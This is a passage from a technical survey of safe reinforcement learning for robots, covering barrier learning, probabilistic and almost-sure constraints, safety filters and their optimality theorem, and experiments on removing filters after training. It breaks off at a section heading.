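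The rule does limit the damage. Since the robot never repeats a marked action, each pair of state and action can cause damage at most once. Castellano and colleagues also count exposure, the number of times the robot takes an unsafe action whether or not anything goes wrong. For a learner that can sample any pair it chooses, they prove that the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair, and hence the expected exposure, is at most

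(L + 1) × |S||A|/ρ × log(|S||A| + 1).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The lag L is the number of steps that can pass before an unsafe action leads to visible damage, and ρ is a lower bound on the probability of any outcome that can occur. With 100 states, 4 actions, a lag of 3 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 96,000 samples.

The learner cannot tell when it has found every unsafe action. It never marks a safe action as unsafe, but an unmarked action may be unsafe and not yet have led to a violation. To claim with 99% confidence that no unsafe pairs remain unmarked, the designer needs about 540,000 samples in this example, and must know L and ρ to calculate that number. The method therefore gives an almost-sure guarantee that the learner will eventually find a safe policy, and a high-probability guarantee that it will do so by a stated time.

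*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the method, shows the effect in a small maze where bumping into a wall counts as damage. Averaged over 1,000 agents, the number of collisions levelled off for agents that used the barrier. Ordinary Q-learning found its way through the maze about as quickly but kept hitting walls, because it chose a random action about one time in ten to explore and sometimes picked one it had already learned was unsafe.

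In the later experiment, a robot moved at constant speed through a square room with an obstacle in the middle. Castellano and colleagues divided its positions, headings and actions into 28,224 state-action pairs and learned the barrier over two million episodes. They then trained two agents to reach a goal. The agent with the barrier succeeded in all 100 test runs, while the agent without it succeeded in 49, both after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000. The comparison leaves out the two million episodes used to learn the barrier, so it does not show that the whole process was faster. Those episodes would be worthwhile if the robot later had to learn many tasks in the same room, since the barrier does not depend on the reward.

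### Allowing a fixed amount of damage

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) allows up to Δ units of damage per run, because some tasks require a little damage. As in Sauté RL, the policy has to depend on how much of this allowance is left. In the paper's example, going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was, while going right ends the run. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A policy that depends only on the position can't do this, because going left doesn't change the position.

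If the expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy that depends only on the position goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its damage averages 5 but reaches 6 or more in about 33% of runs, since (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33.

The learner has to find the smallest allowance k(s, a) with which the robot can safely take action a. It is the highest value, over all the next states s′ that could follow, of

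(1 if the move to s′ can cause damage, otherwise 0) + minₐ′ k(s′, a′).

Suppose an action can take the robot to one of two places. If it goes to the first, it suffers 1 unit of damage on the way but needs no allowance after that. If it goes to the second, it arrives unharmed but needs an allowance of 2 from there. The action requires an allowance of 2, the larger of 1 + 0 and 0 + 2.

The answer depends on which outcomes are possible and not on how likely they are, so the learner does not need to estimate any probabilities. It only has to see every possible outcome at least once. If none has a probability below μ, then N tries of an action miss a given outcome with probability at most (1 − μ)ᴺ. Adding up these chances over all the outcomes shows that

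N ≥ (1/μ) × log(2|S|²|A|/δ)

tries of each action in each state are enough to see everything with probability 1 − δ. For 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, that is about 1,590 tries.

The guarantee therefore depends on the assumed value of μ. If a dangerous outcome has a probability of 0.0001 instead of at least 0.01, the learner has an 85% chance of never seeing it in 1,590 tries. If the learner misses it, it will set the required allowance too low, and the policy may be unsafe despite the almost-sure constraint. No amount of data from the robot can rule out rarer outcomes, so μ has to come from knowledge of how the robot works.

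### Bounding the chance that a run fails

When some risk is unavoidable, the natural constraint is on the probability that a whole run stays safe. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require

P(sₜ is safe for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

An algorithm can learn to keep the probability of an unsafe run at or below δ by scoring each run 1 if every step was safe and 0 otherwise. In a 200-step run, that single score gives little information about which action was at fault, so estimates of how to improve the policy vary widely. The usual alternative, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, gives the algorithm a signal at every step but is stricter than necessary.

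Chen and Paternain divide the run into overlapping windows of N + 1 steps, count a window as safe if all its steps are safe, and limit the expected number of unsafe windows to δ. A run is unsafe exactly when at least one of its windows is, so by Boole's inequality the probability of an unsafe run is also at most δ. Windows can range from a single step (N = 0) to the whole run (N = T).

Larger windows do not always bring the constraint closer to the whole-run constraint, contrary to their argument. Suppose that some runs have a single unsafe step near the middle and the rest have none. With δ = 5%, the step-counting and whole-run constraints both allow up to 5% of runs to have the unsafe step. With N = 5, the unsafe step is counted in six windows, so the windowed constraint allows it on at most 0.83% of runs.

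Their algorithm enforces the window constraint only indirectly, by adding a bonus λ to the reward at each step that completes a safe window. It adjusts λ based on whether each whole run was safe. With a target of 95%, an unsafe run raises λ by 0.95 times a step size and a safe run lowers it by 0.05 times the same step size, so λ stays constant on average when 95% of runs are safe. The guarantee covers policies that satisfy the window constraint, and the algorithm does not check whether its policies do.

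Chen and Paternain tested it with N = 5 on six tasks in which a simulated ball or car has to run down a lane, drive in circles or reach goals. The table gives the share of safe runs near the end of training:

| Task | Counting steps | Whole run | Six-step windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 60% | 61% | 87% |
| Ball, circle | 63% | 81% | 84% |
| Ball, reach | 66% | 76% | 80% |
| Car, run | 56% | 87% | 88% |
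| Car, circle | 75% | 96% | 82% |
| Car, reach | 89% | 97% | 88% |

The windows gave the safest policies in four tasks, and always much more reward than the whole-run signal. But they missed the 95% target in every task, with violations on 12% to 20% of runs instead of at most 5%. The whole-run signal met the target twice, but with much less reward. In the car's goal task, for example, its mean reward was 0.01, compared with 1.69 for the windows.

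### Bounding the highest cost of a run

The probability of a violation does not measure how serious it is. SCPO's successor, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (ASCPO), addresses this by bounding each run's highest cost with high probability.

The mean highest cost alone gives only a loose bound of this kind, through Markov's inequality. Taking into account how much the highest cost varies between runs can give a tighter one. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with mean m and standard deviation σ satisfies

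P(quantity ≥ m + kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

If the highest cost in a run has a mean m of 0.1 and a standard deviation σ of 0.2, then at most 10% of runs reach m + 3σ = 0.7. Lowering that bound to 1% takes a k of about 10, which gives a level of m + kσ = 2.1. Markov's inequality would give a level of 10 for the same 1%. A constraint on m + kσ therefore penalises a policy that is usually harmless but occasionally very dangerous, even when its mean cost is low.

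The algorithm has to estimate the mean and spread of the cost from a limited set of runs. If 1% of runs have a large cost, a batch of 30 contains none of them 74% of the time. Both estimates may then be close to zero, and the policy will appear to satisfy almost any limit. Small batches therefore tend to miss the rare runs that high-probability bounds depend on.

### What each method must know in advance

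The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designer can supply:

| Method | What it bounds | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sauté RL | Total cost of almost every run | A cost signal, a budget and the penalty n |
| Barrier learning | Any damage, almost surely | A damage signal and a finite list of states and actions; L and ρ to know when learning is complete |
| Damage allowance | Amount of damage, almost surely | The same signal and list, the allowance Δ, and μ |
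| Safe windows | Probability of an unsafe run | A label for each step as safe or unsafe, δ, and the length of a run |
| ASCPO | Highest cost, with high probability | A cost signal, a limit and a confidence level |
| Anytime planning | Total cost at every step, almost surely | The possible costs of every action and the probabilities of every transition |

Of the methods in the table, planning under an anytime constraint requires the most knowledge, and it is the only one that can produce a safe policy before the robot has moved. McMahan and Zhu also show how to learn such a policy when the transitions are unknown, but they leave open how to avoid violations during learning. Sootla and colleagues also list violations during training as a limitation of their method, and suggest combining it with methods that prevent them. ISSA could be one such method if the designer can supply a function that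 predicts the next state. For a robot with a good simulator but no reliable figure for its rarest failures, that function may be easier to obtain than ρ or μ.

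## Keeping the filter in deployment

A designer who has a function that predicts the next state during training may be able to keep using it in deployment. If the same filter runs in both phases, training and deployment match by construction, and the designer doesn't have to show that the policy would be safe without the filter. The remaining question is how much the filter reduces reward.

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter does not reduce a policy's long-run performance if the filter blocks actions only when safety requires it. They note a common belief that hard safety constraints limit how well a policy can eventually perform.

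### The problem with a constraint and the problem with a filter

The proof compares two decision problems. A safety-critical MDP is an ordinary MDP with a set of failure states that the agent must never enter:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to P(sₜ is never a failure state) = 1.

Let Ω* be the largest invariant safe set. An action is safe in state s if every next state it could lead to lies in Ω*. For example, when the car approaching the wall is at position 7 with speed 3, full braking is its only safe action.

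No policy that depends only on the present state can, with probability one, avoid failure from a state outside Ω*. If one could, that state and all the states the policy might reach from it would form an invariant safe set. Adding them to Ω* would then give a larger such set, but Ω* is already the largest. The policies that satisfy the constraint from every state in Ω* are therefore the ones that always choose safe actions.

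A perfect filter F turns each proposal a into an action F(s, a) and meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

- F(s, a) is safe, whatever the proposal.
- F(s, a) = a if the proposal is already safe.

For the line robot, the projection filter and the filter that switches to a fallback are perfect. The barrier filter isn't perfect, because it shortens some safe moves.

The filtered MDP is the same problem with the filter built into the environment. The agent may propose any action a in state s, but F(s, a) determines the next state and the reward. The filtered MDP has no constraint, because no proposal can cause a failure.

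### Theorem 1 and its proof

The theorem assumes that every episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the transitions, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions:

1. Learning is safe. Whatever policies an algorithm tries during training, the filtered robot stays in Ω*.
2. Convergence carries over. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
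3. The result is optimal. If a policy is within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered MDP, then running it through the same filter gives a safe policy within ε of the best safe policy in the original problem.

The first part follows by induction. The robot starts in Ω*, and from any state in Ω* the filter's output leads to another state in Ω*.

The second part holds because the filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP. The algorithm observes a state, its own proposal, a reward and the next state. Neither the world nor the filter changes, so the same state and proposal always produce the same distribution over rewards and next states. The algorithm's convergence proof therefore applies without modification.

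The third part compares the best achievable value in the two problems. In the filtered MDP, the best value V(s) solves

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, F(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows F(s, a). In the safety-critical MDP, it solves

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

Over all proposals a, the possible values of F(s, a) are exactly the safe actions. The first condition ensures that every value is safe, and the second ensures that every safe action is included. At position 8, for example, the line robot can propose anything from −3 to 3, and the executed actions are the safe ones, from −3 to 2. The two equations therefore maximise over the same executed actions. With a discount factor below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the best values are equal.

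The trained policy and its filter together form a single rule that maps states to safe actions. This rule visits the same states and earns the same rewards in both problems, so if it falls short by at most ε in one, the same bound holds in the other.

SAILR's theorem also has an ε for imperfect training, but that ε adds to the risk of failure because the robot runs without interventions. When the filter stays on in deployment, ε reduces only the reward, so even a policy too badly trained to be useful is still safe if the filter is perfect.

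### Every outcome for safety, an average for reward

Whether an action counts as safe depends on which outcomes are possible, regardless of how likely they are. Probabilities still matter for reward, which is an expected value. Oh and colleagues present this combination as an advantage because it protects against rare events without planning for the worst case in everything else.

Suppose the line robot's moves are exact except that, once in a million steps, it slips forward by an extra 0.5. The filter must then stop it from aiming beyond 9.5, just as it would if the robot slipped on every second step. But the expected reward from any plan would differ between the two cases, and the best policy might too.

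The filter does not depend on the task. Oh and colleagues point out that a designer can compute it once and reuse it for any number of policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the failure states stay the same. Their definition also implies that the filter remains perfect even if the probabilities change, provided that the set of possible outcomes does not.

The filter can restrict the robot at every step because of a very unlikely outcome. If reward increases with position, the robot permanently gives up half a unit of position, and the reward that comes with it, to guard against a one-in-a-million slip. A designer who finds this excessive would want a high-probability guarantee instead. If the slip has no upper limit, Ω* is empty and the theorem does not apply.

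Oh and colleagues call their guarantee "categorical". It sets the probability of failure to exactly zero, so it holds almost surely, and it covers every trajectory when each step has finitely many possible outcomes. It does not cover the reward on any one run. By the theorem's measure, a policy that earns 10 on a fifth of its runs and 0 on the rest is better than one that always earns 1.

### If the filter blocks some safe actions

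The proof of optimality needs the filter to be able to output every safe action. Suppose the line robot starts at 8, its reward is the ground it gains, and γ is 0.9. With the projection filter, it can move 2 at once for a total of 2. The barrier filter lets it use only half of its remaining room at each step, so the best it can do is

1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82,

a loss of 9%. If the only reward is for reaching position 10 exactly, the loss is total, because the robot gets ever closer to 10 without arriving.

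The same proof gives a weaker result for a strict but safe filter. If we replace "safe actions" with "actions the filter can output" in the second equation, the two equations match again. Training behind the filter can therefore reach the best policy that the filter permits, and the designer loses only the difference between that policy and the best safe one.

The best achievable reward does not depend on which replacement a perfect filter picks for an unsafe proposal, because the policy can always propose the best safe action itself. This addresses an old worry about chatter. Behind the switching filter, a line robot that always proposes 3 will bounce between positions 8 and 5. A policy trained behind that filter would learn to propose 2 at position 8, because proposing 3 there sends the robot backwards.

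The policy has to train with the filter it will be deployed with. With the projection filter, always proposing 3 is an optimal way to make progress. If the designer then deploys that policy with the switching filter, the robot goes back to bouncing between 8 and 5. Both filters are perfect, so the robot is safe with either, but changing the filter adds chatter and has no benefit.

### What the learning algorithm has to supply

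The theorem guarantees convergence behind the filter only for algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee without it. Oh and colleagues list tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action, a class of actor-critic methods, and soft policy iteration, the idealised procedure behind the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm. The neural networks in their experiments only approximate these procedures. If an algorithm converges to a mediocre policy without the filter, the theorem guarantees only that it will do so with the filter too.

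The side conditions of the original proof must hold as well. Q-learning, for example, has to keep trying every action in every state, and a filter can make some states harder to reach. Suppose two safe rooms are connected only by a corridor that the robot must never enter. The filter keeps the robot in the room where it starts, so it learns about both rooms only if some training episodes start in each.

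The assumption that transitions stay fixed fails when the world changes, for example because another agent is learning too. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) extends the result to two-player games in which each player has a perfect filter that works against anything the opponent might do. If neither player can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the real game, because a better safe policy would pass through the filter unchanged and so would also have been better in the filtered game. The theorem covers only opponents that also restrict themselves to safe policies, so a reckless opponent might still be able to exploit a robot that always gives way.

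### Tests on Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it drives around a circle as fast as it can without crossing the wall. They trained each method with five random seeds and compared the methods after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

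They used two filters, which share a learned fallback policy but judge proposals in different ways.

The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the proposal only if the car stops safely in the simulation. Every accepted action therefore comes with a safe way to stop, which the car follows if the filter rejects the next proposal. This guarantee does not depend on how well the fallback has learned. It holds because the simulator predicts the car's motion exactly and a stationary car is safe in these tasks.

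The value-based filter switches to the fallback when a neural network classifies the proposal as unsafe. It takes much less computation to run, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because the network can be wrong.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task with any seed. The value-based filter had some, though fewer than either baseline. The baselines were ordinary SAC, with episodes that ended at the first violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and SAC had the most on Circle.

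These counts cover only the training of the task policy. Oh and colleagues first trained the fallback policy for two million steps, 20 times as many as they allowed for the Goal task. They also chose the value-based filter's threshold by comparing returns and violations across a range of candidates, so its results probably look somewhat better than they would with a threshold fixed in advance.

On Goal, the filtered policies ended with about the same return as SAC. CPO was well below them at 100,000 steps but eventually caught up. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and reached a clearly higher return than all the others, including CPO even after CPO had trained for much longer.

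The theorem cannot explain this last result. A policy that never causes a violation earns the same reward with or without the filter, so the best possible policy for the SAC baseline is at least as good as the best filtered one. SAC must have learned a worse policy than it could have. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by removing unproductive exploration near the wall. The experiments show that filtering need not hurt learning and can speed it up. A direct test of the theorem would have to compare the filtered policy with the true optimum, which is unknown for these tasks.

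Keeping the rollout-based filter also requires an accurate onboard simulator and up to 100 simulated steps for every real one. Sun et al. and Yang et al. removed their filters in deployment because of similar burdens.

### Many proposals, one action

At position 8, the projection filter turns every proposal above 2 into 2, so the line robot gets the same reward for all of them. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

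With more than one dimension, a projection may lose only part of the information. Suppose a robot chooses its rightward and forward speeds, and a wall limits the rightward speed to 1. The proposals (1.5, 2) and (3, 2) both become (1, 2). The filter discards how far each proposal exceeded the limit but keeps the forward speed. If a second wall also limits the forward speed to 1, every proposal that exceeds both limits becomes (1, 1), so the filter discards the proposed forward speed too.

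Aliasing can stop a policy from improving. Suppose that at position 8 the best action is 1, but the policy currently proposes 3 and the filter executes 2. Many algorithms train a critic to predict the total reward after each proposal, then shift the policy's proposal in the direction that increases the prediction. A perfectly accurate critic gives the same prediction for every proposal from 2 to 3, because the filter executes 2 for all of them, so its slope at 3 is zero and the proposal doesn't move. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. An inaccurate critic may do better, because its errors can create a slope that happens to point the right way.

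A simulated quadrotor whose best action is safe illustrates the problem. After 50 updates with the filter in place, the policy still proposed an unsafe action, and the projected action was not the best one either.

### Filtering the environment or the policy

A designer can treat the filter as the last layer of the policy instead of as part of the environment. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how changing the proposed action would change the filter's output. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same in both designs, because the policy and filter together produce the same runs in either one. For one class of algorithms with stochastic policies, even the updates are identical, because these algorithms learn the value of states rather than of actions.

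With deterministic policies, the two designs learn differently. Moving the filter into the policy avoids the flat critic, but unsafe proposals still produce a zero update. For the line robot at 8, the filter outputs the smaller of a and 2, which has slope 1 when a is below 2 and slope 0 when a is above 2. Because the zero comes from the filter, an error in the critic can't make the update nonzero, as it could in the other design.

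The remedy in the first design is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. In the second, the designer can penalise the correction directly in the policy's update, or train a second critic to predict future corrections.

Markgraf and colleagues compared the designs on four control tasks using TD3, a deterministic algorithm. They trained each version seven times and tried four penalty weights. The table gives the mean returns (higher is better) with the best weight and remedy for each task.

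| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Stabilising a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigating around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter works better in the environment than in the policy on every task except the pendulum, but with a remedy, the policy version matches or beats the environment version. The results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 in the navigation task, and choosing the best weight afterwards favours the versions with remedies. The policy version also took 3.5 to 12 times as long to train. A designer without time to tune weights can reasonably leave the filter in the environment.

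### Optimal behind the filter and unsafe without it

Aliasing also means that proving a policy optimal behind a projection filter does not show that it is safe without the filter. If an optimal policy sometimes proposes an action on the boundary of the safe set, we can replace that proposal with an unsafe one that the filter projects to the same action. The robot's behaviour and reward do not change, so the new policy is also optimal. This is why the line robot's careful policy and the policy that always proposes 3 earn the same reward, although only the careful one is safe without the filter.

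Theorem 1 therefore applies to the policy and filter together. It gives no reason to expect trajectory equivalence, which requires a run without interventions. If the filter crashes, or takes too long and the controller carries out the raw proposal, the theorem no longer covers the robot.

In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, policies relied heavily on the filter. The quadrotor policy trained using TD3 with the filter in the environment triggered an average of 194 interventions per run, and a policy trained using A2C triggered 199.9. The filter uses a conservative safe set, so an intervention does not prove that the quadrotor would have failed without it, but these policies clearly did not learn to stay within the filter's limits.

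In theory, penalizing corrections solves this without lowering the best achievable reward. A policy could always propose the filter's output instead of its original action. A projection filter would leave that output unchanged, so the robot would move in the same way and earn the same reward without the penalty. Every policy that is optimal under the penalty therefore avoids interventions with probability one.

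In real training, which does not reach the optimum, the penalty can hurt performance. In the energy task, a penalty weight of 1 reduced TD3's interventions from 17 per run to none, but the mean return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. In the navigation task, the same weight raised A2C's interventions from 57 to 100 per run and lowered its return from −19.5 to −50.2. A designer who wants to remove the filter later cannot assume that removing it is safe just because training included a penalty.

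### Learning the filter

A perfect filter requires the largest invariant safe set. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods for computing this set become impractical beyond about six state dimensions. A humanoid robot has far more. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead train neural networks to compute the set.

They start from a harm function h(s), which is positive in unsafe states and larger for worse violations. A safety critic learns Q(s, a), the lowest peak harm the robot can still achieve after taking action a in state s. It solves

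Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(f(s, a), a′) },

so the peak is either the present harm or the best achievable peak from the next state on. An action is safe if Q(s, a) ≤ 0. A second network, the backup actor, learns to find the least harmful action.

The filter is a third network. It takes the state and the proposal, and training adjusts its output a to minimise

‖a − proposal‖² + λ max{Q(s, a) + δ, 0},

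where δ is a safety margin and λ sets the weight of safety. In deployment, the robot only has to run the task policy and the filter network, with no simulator and no search. In one comparison, a numerical search over 1,025 sampled actions took 18 times as long.

The weight λ has to be large enough. With the line robot at position 8, a proposed action of 3 and no margin, the filter minimises (a − 3)² + λ max{a − 2, 0}. If λ is 1, the minimum is at 2.5, and the corrected action still takes the robot over the drop. If λ is 2 or more, the minimum is at 2. In a simple task where a point moves along a line, Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the maximum λ to a quarter of its value reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%.

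Their Lemma 1 applies the theorem of Oh and colleagues to this design. If the filter is perfect, the best return achievable with it equals the best return of any safe policy. They add that the lemma gives no guarantee for the deployed controller, because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one. The critic has errors and discounts future harm, and λ is finite. The filter also keeps changing while the task policy trains, so the convergence part of the theorem does not cover their main training procedure.

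The evidence for the approximation is therefore experimental. The optimal controller is known for the point task, so FAITH can be compared with the true optimum there, unlike in Safety Gymnasium. FAITH's return was −220.6, within 0.6% of the optimal −219.4, and every run that started from a state where safety was possible was safe. Training a new policy behind a finished, fixed filter gave almost the same return, which supports reusing one filter for several policies.

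Another comparison shows why the policy should train with its filter. In a version of the Circle task, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy without accounting for the filter's effect and then ran it through the filter. The mean return dropped from 19.2 to 9.0.

The largest test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to follow walking commands without any part of its body entering a protected region. Each controller made 4,096 runs:

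| Controller | Safe runs | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Walking policy without a filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier filter, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Barrier filter, second-strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier filter, third-strictest setting | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The barrier filter, which treats the humanoid as a simple moving body, lost at least 10% at the two settings where it was as safe as FAITH. When its return was nearly the same as FAITH's, it had 12 unsafe runs, compared with 2 for FAITH.

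The first row comes from a separate policy that never trained with a filter, so it does not show the effect of removing FAITH's filter. The 99.95% is a frequency measured over 4,096 runs, 2 of which failed. The true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%, and this estimate applies only to simulated runs like those in the test. A perfect filter would have had no failures, because a robot that starts at rest outside the region can always stay where it is.

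In a harder version, the robot gets a push at the start, sometimes so strong that it may have no safe action. Theorem 1 does not cover such starts, and a projection fails because there is no safe action to project onto. FAITH's filter still works when every action has a positive Q, because a large λ makes it select nearly the least harmful one. The selected action's Q is at most D²/λ above the lowest available, where D is the greatest distance between two actions, because any larger gap would raise the harm term by more than staying close to the proposal could offset.

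The filtered humanoid learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected region. It was safe in 85.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% without a filter. The strictest barrier filter was safe in 84.5%, and the one-point difference could be due to chance. FAITH kept only 65% of the unfiltered return, a much larger loss than in ordinary walking. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the behaviour on a physical humanoid, with boxes in place of a person, but did not measure how often it failed.

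## Experiments with the filter removed

FAITH's humanoid keeps its filter in deployment, so its results do not show how safe the walking policy would be alone. To find out, researchers have to train a policy behind a filter and then run it with the filter removed. Yang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Wagener and colleagues all did this with simulated robots. Their results suggest that a policy usually does not learn to be safe from the filter alone, but often does if training also penalises the proposals that the filter rejects.

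### A filter, a penalty, both or neither

Yang and colleagues ran the clearest comparison, in which a simulated robot has to cross a square area to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The start, the goal and the obstacles are random. They trained one policy with a barrier filter, one with a penalty for proposed actions that break the barrier rule, one with both and one with neither. They tested the policies in 1,000 random environments, and tested the two trained with the filter once with it and once without it.

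| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Success means reaching the goal. Some failures may therefore be runs that ran out of time, especially the 1% with the filter on.

The policy trained with the filter but no penalty performs as well as the best policy when the filter is on, but without the filter it does worse than the policy trained with neither. The filter changes only the part of the velocity that points at the nearest obstacle, so a robot that heads straight for its goal slides around whatever is in the way. During training, the policy earns the full reward for progress and the robot never collides, so the policy has no reason to learn to steer. When the filter is removed, the same proposed velocities take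 the robot into the obstacle. The policy trained with neither lost reward when it crashed during training, so it had some reason to learn to steer.

It did not lose much, though. A step of full-speed progress earned 20 points and a collision cost 1, which probably explains part of its poor result. The penalty for breaking the barrier rule was far stronger:

100 × (min{∇h·v + αh, 0} + exp(−‖v − v*‖²/0.25) − 1),

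where v is the proposed velocity, v* is the filter's replacement and α sets how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. The first term measures how far the proposal exceeds the permitted approach speed. The exponential term penalises the size of the correction but levels off for large ones. A proposal that approaches an obstacle 0.1 too fast loses about 14 points, and one that approaches 2 too fast loses about 300. A fairer baseline would have had a collision penalty of similar strength.

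The penalty seems to account for nearly all of the safety that remains without the filter. Adding the filter to training raised the unfiltered success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference of eight environments, which could easily be chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's velocity, the gap grew, with success rates of 91.7% for the policy trained with the filter and 87.6% for the one trained without it. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of environments, but retraining the policies might still change it. The filter mainly helped by preventing violations during training. Even for the policy trained with both the penalty and the filter, removing the filter raised the number of failures from 10 to 73 per thousand runs.

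They also ran a physical humanoid robot without a filter, using a policy trained with both. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands pointed into them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre risers, where it caught its feet when using a policy trained with neither. These demonstrations do not give a failure rate because failures were not counted.

### S-3PO on nine tasks

Sun and colleagues tested S-3PO on nine tasks in which a simulated robot drives, swims or walks to a goal. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can enter, at a cost equal to how far inside it is. Pillars are solid, and each step of contact has a cost of 1. They trained each method with two random seeds for 200 epochs of 30,000 steps, or 250 epochs for the two-legged robot. After each epoch, they ran the S-3PO policy for 10,000 steps without the filter.

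The most informative comparison is with TRPO-ISSA, which trains TRPO, an ordinary algorithm, behind the same filter but without an imaginary cost. SCPO constrains the actual cost and never uses a filter. The table gives the mean cost per episode without the filter and the share of steps at which the filter intervened when it was on, both after the final epoch.

| Task | S-3PO cost | TRPO-ISSA cost | SCPO cost | S-3PO interventions | TRPO-ISSA interventions |
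|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 1 hazard | 0 | 0 | 0.033 | 2.9% | 27.1% |
| Point robot, 4 hazards | 0 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 1.2% | 17.8% |
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 3.4% | 34.3% |
| Point robot, 1 pillar | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.6% | 31.7% |
| Point robot, 4 pillars | 0.011 | 0.120 | 0.006 | 1.2% | 20.4% |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 0.015 | 0.691 | 0.259 | 2.3% | 35.2% |
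| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.031 | 0.260 | 0.392 | 3.8% | 12.4% |
| Four-legged, 1 hazard | 0 | 0.383 | 0.238 | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| Two-legged, 1 hazard | 0.344 | 0.354 | 0.142 | 3.2% | 3.2% |

With the filter removed, S-3PO had a lower cost than TRPO-ISSA in six tasks, and both had zero cost in two. S-3PO also made filter interventions much rarer in every task except the one with the two-legged robot, where it had no effect on how often they occurred. But its cost without the filter was zero in only four tasks, and in three of the others SCPO, which never had a filter, had a lower cost.

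This safety came with lower reward. S-3PO's unfiltered return was below plain TRPO's by 2% with one pillar, 16% for the four-legged robot and 22% with eight pillars.

Sun and colleagues describe training as free of violations, but their figures only partly support this. In the final epoch, S-3PO's cost with the filter on was zero in seven tasks and 0.0001 for the swimmer. For the two-legged robot it was 0.27, slightly higher than the 0.24 for plain TRPO, which had no filter.

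On the four-legged robot, with the filter on, S-3PO had no cost but TRPO-ISSA had a cost of 0.35, almost as much as TRPO without a filter. The filter alone therefore gave this robot very little protection, and much of S-3PO's safety must have come from what its policy had learned. This is consistent with the earlier doubt about whether the filter's safety theorem covers legged robots.

Results from the final epoch may also omit earlier violations. S-3PO's reported average cost with eight pillars was 0.0002 per step over all of training, which would mean about 1,200 steps of contact in six million. However, for every method, the paper gives identical averages for filtered training and unfiltered tests. One set is probably a copy of the other, so the contacts may have happened in the tests.

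### Safe by the cost and unsafe by the index

With one hazard, the filter corrected TRPO-ISSA at 27% of steps, yet the same policy had no cost without the filter. This is consistent with the result that any intervention by ISSA means the unfiltered run becomes unsafe, because "unsafe" there refers to the safety index, while the cost counts only entering the hazard. A robot that always brakes late but stops before the hazard triggers the filter and has no cost.

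The unfiltered tests therefore do not test trajectory equivalence. On the same task, the filter still intervened on S-3PO at 2.9% of steps, so filtered and unfiltered runs must often have diverged. The tests measure whether the robot stays out of the hazards after they diverge, which Lemma 5 does not cover. On the eight-hazard task, S-3PO had a tenth as many interventions as TRPO-ISSA but twice its unfiltered cost.

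Sun and colleagues also compared the imaginary cost with a simpler cost equal to the size of the filter's correction. When they trained S-3PO with each on the four-hazard task, the imaginary cost led to a lower cost rate. The evidence is a pair of curves for a single task with a simple robot. The argument for the imaginary cost is strongest for robots whose corrections affect safety very differently at different speeds, so a comparison on the swimmer or the legged robots would have tested it better.

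### SAILR with good and bad intervention rules

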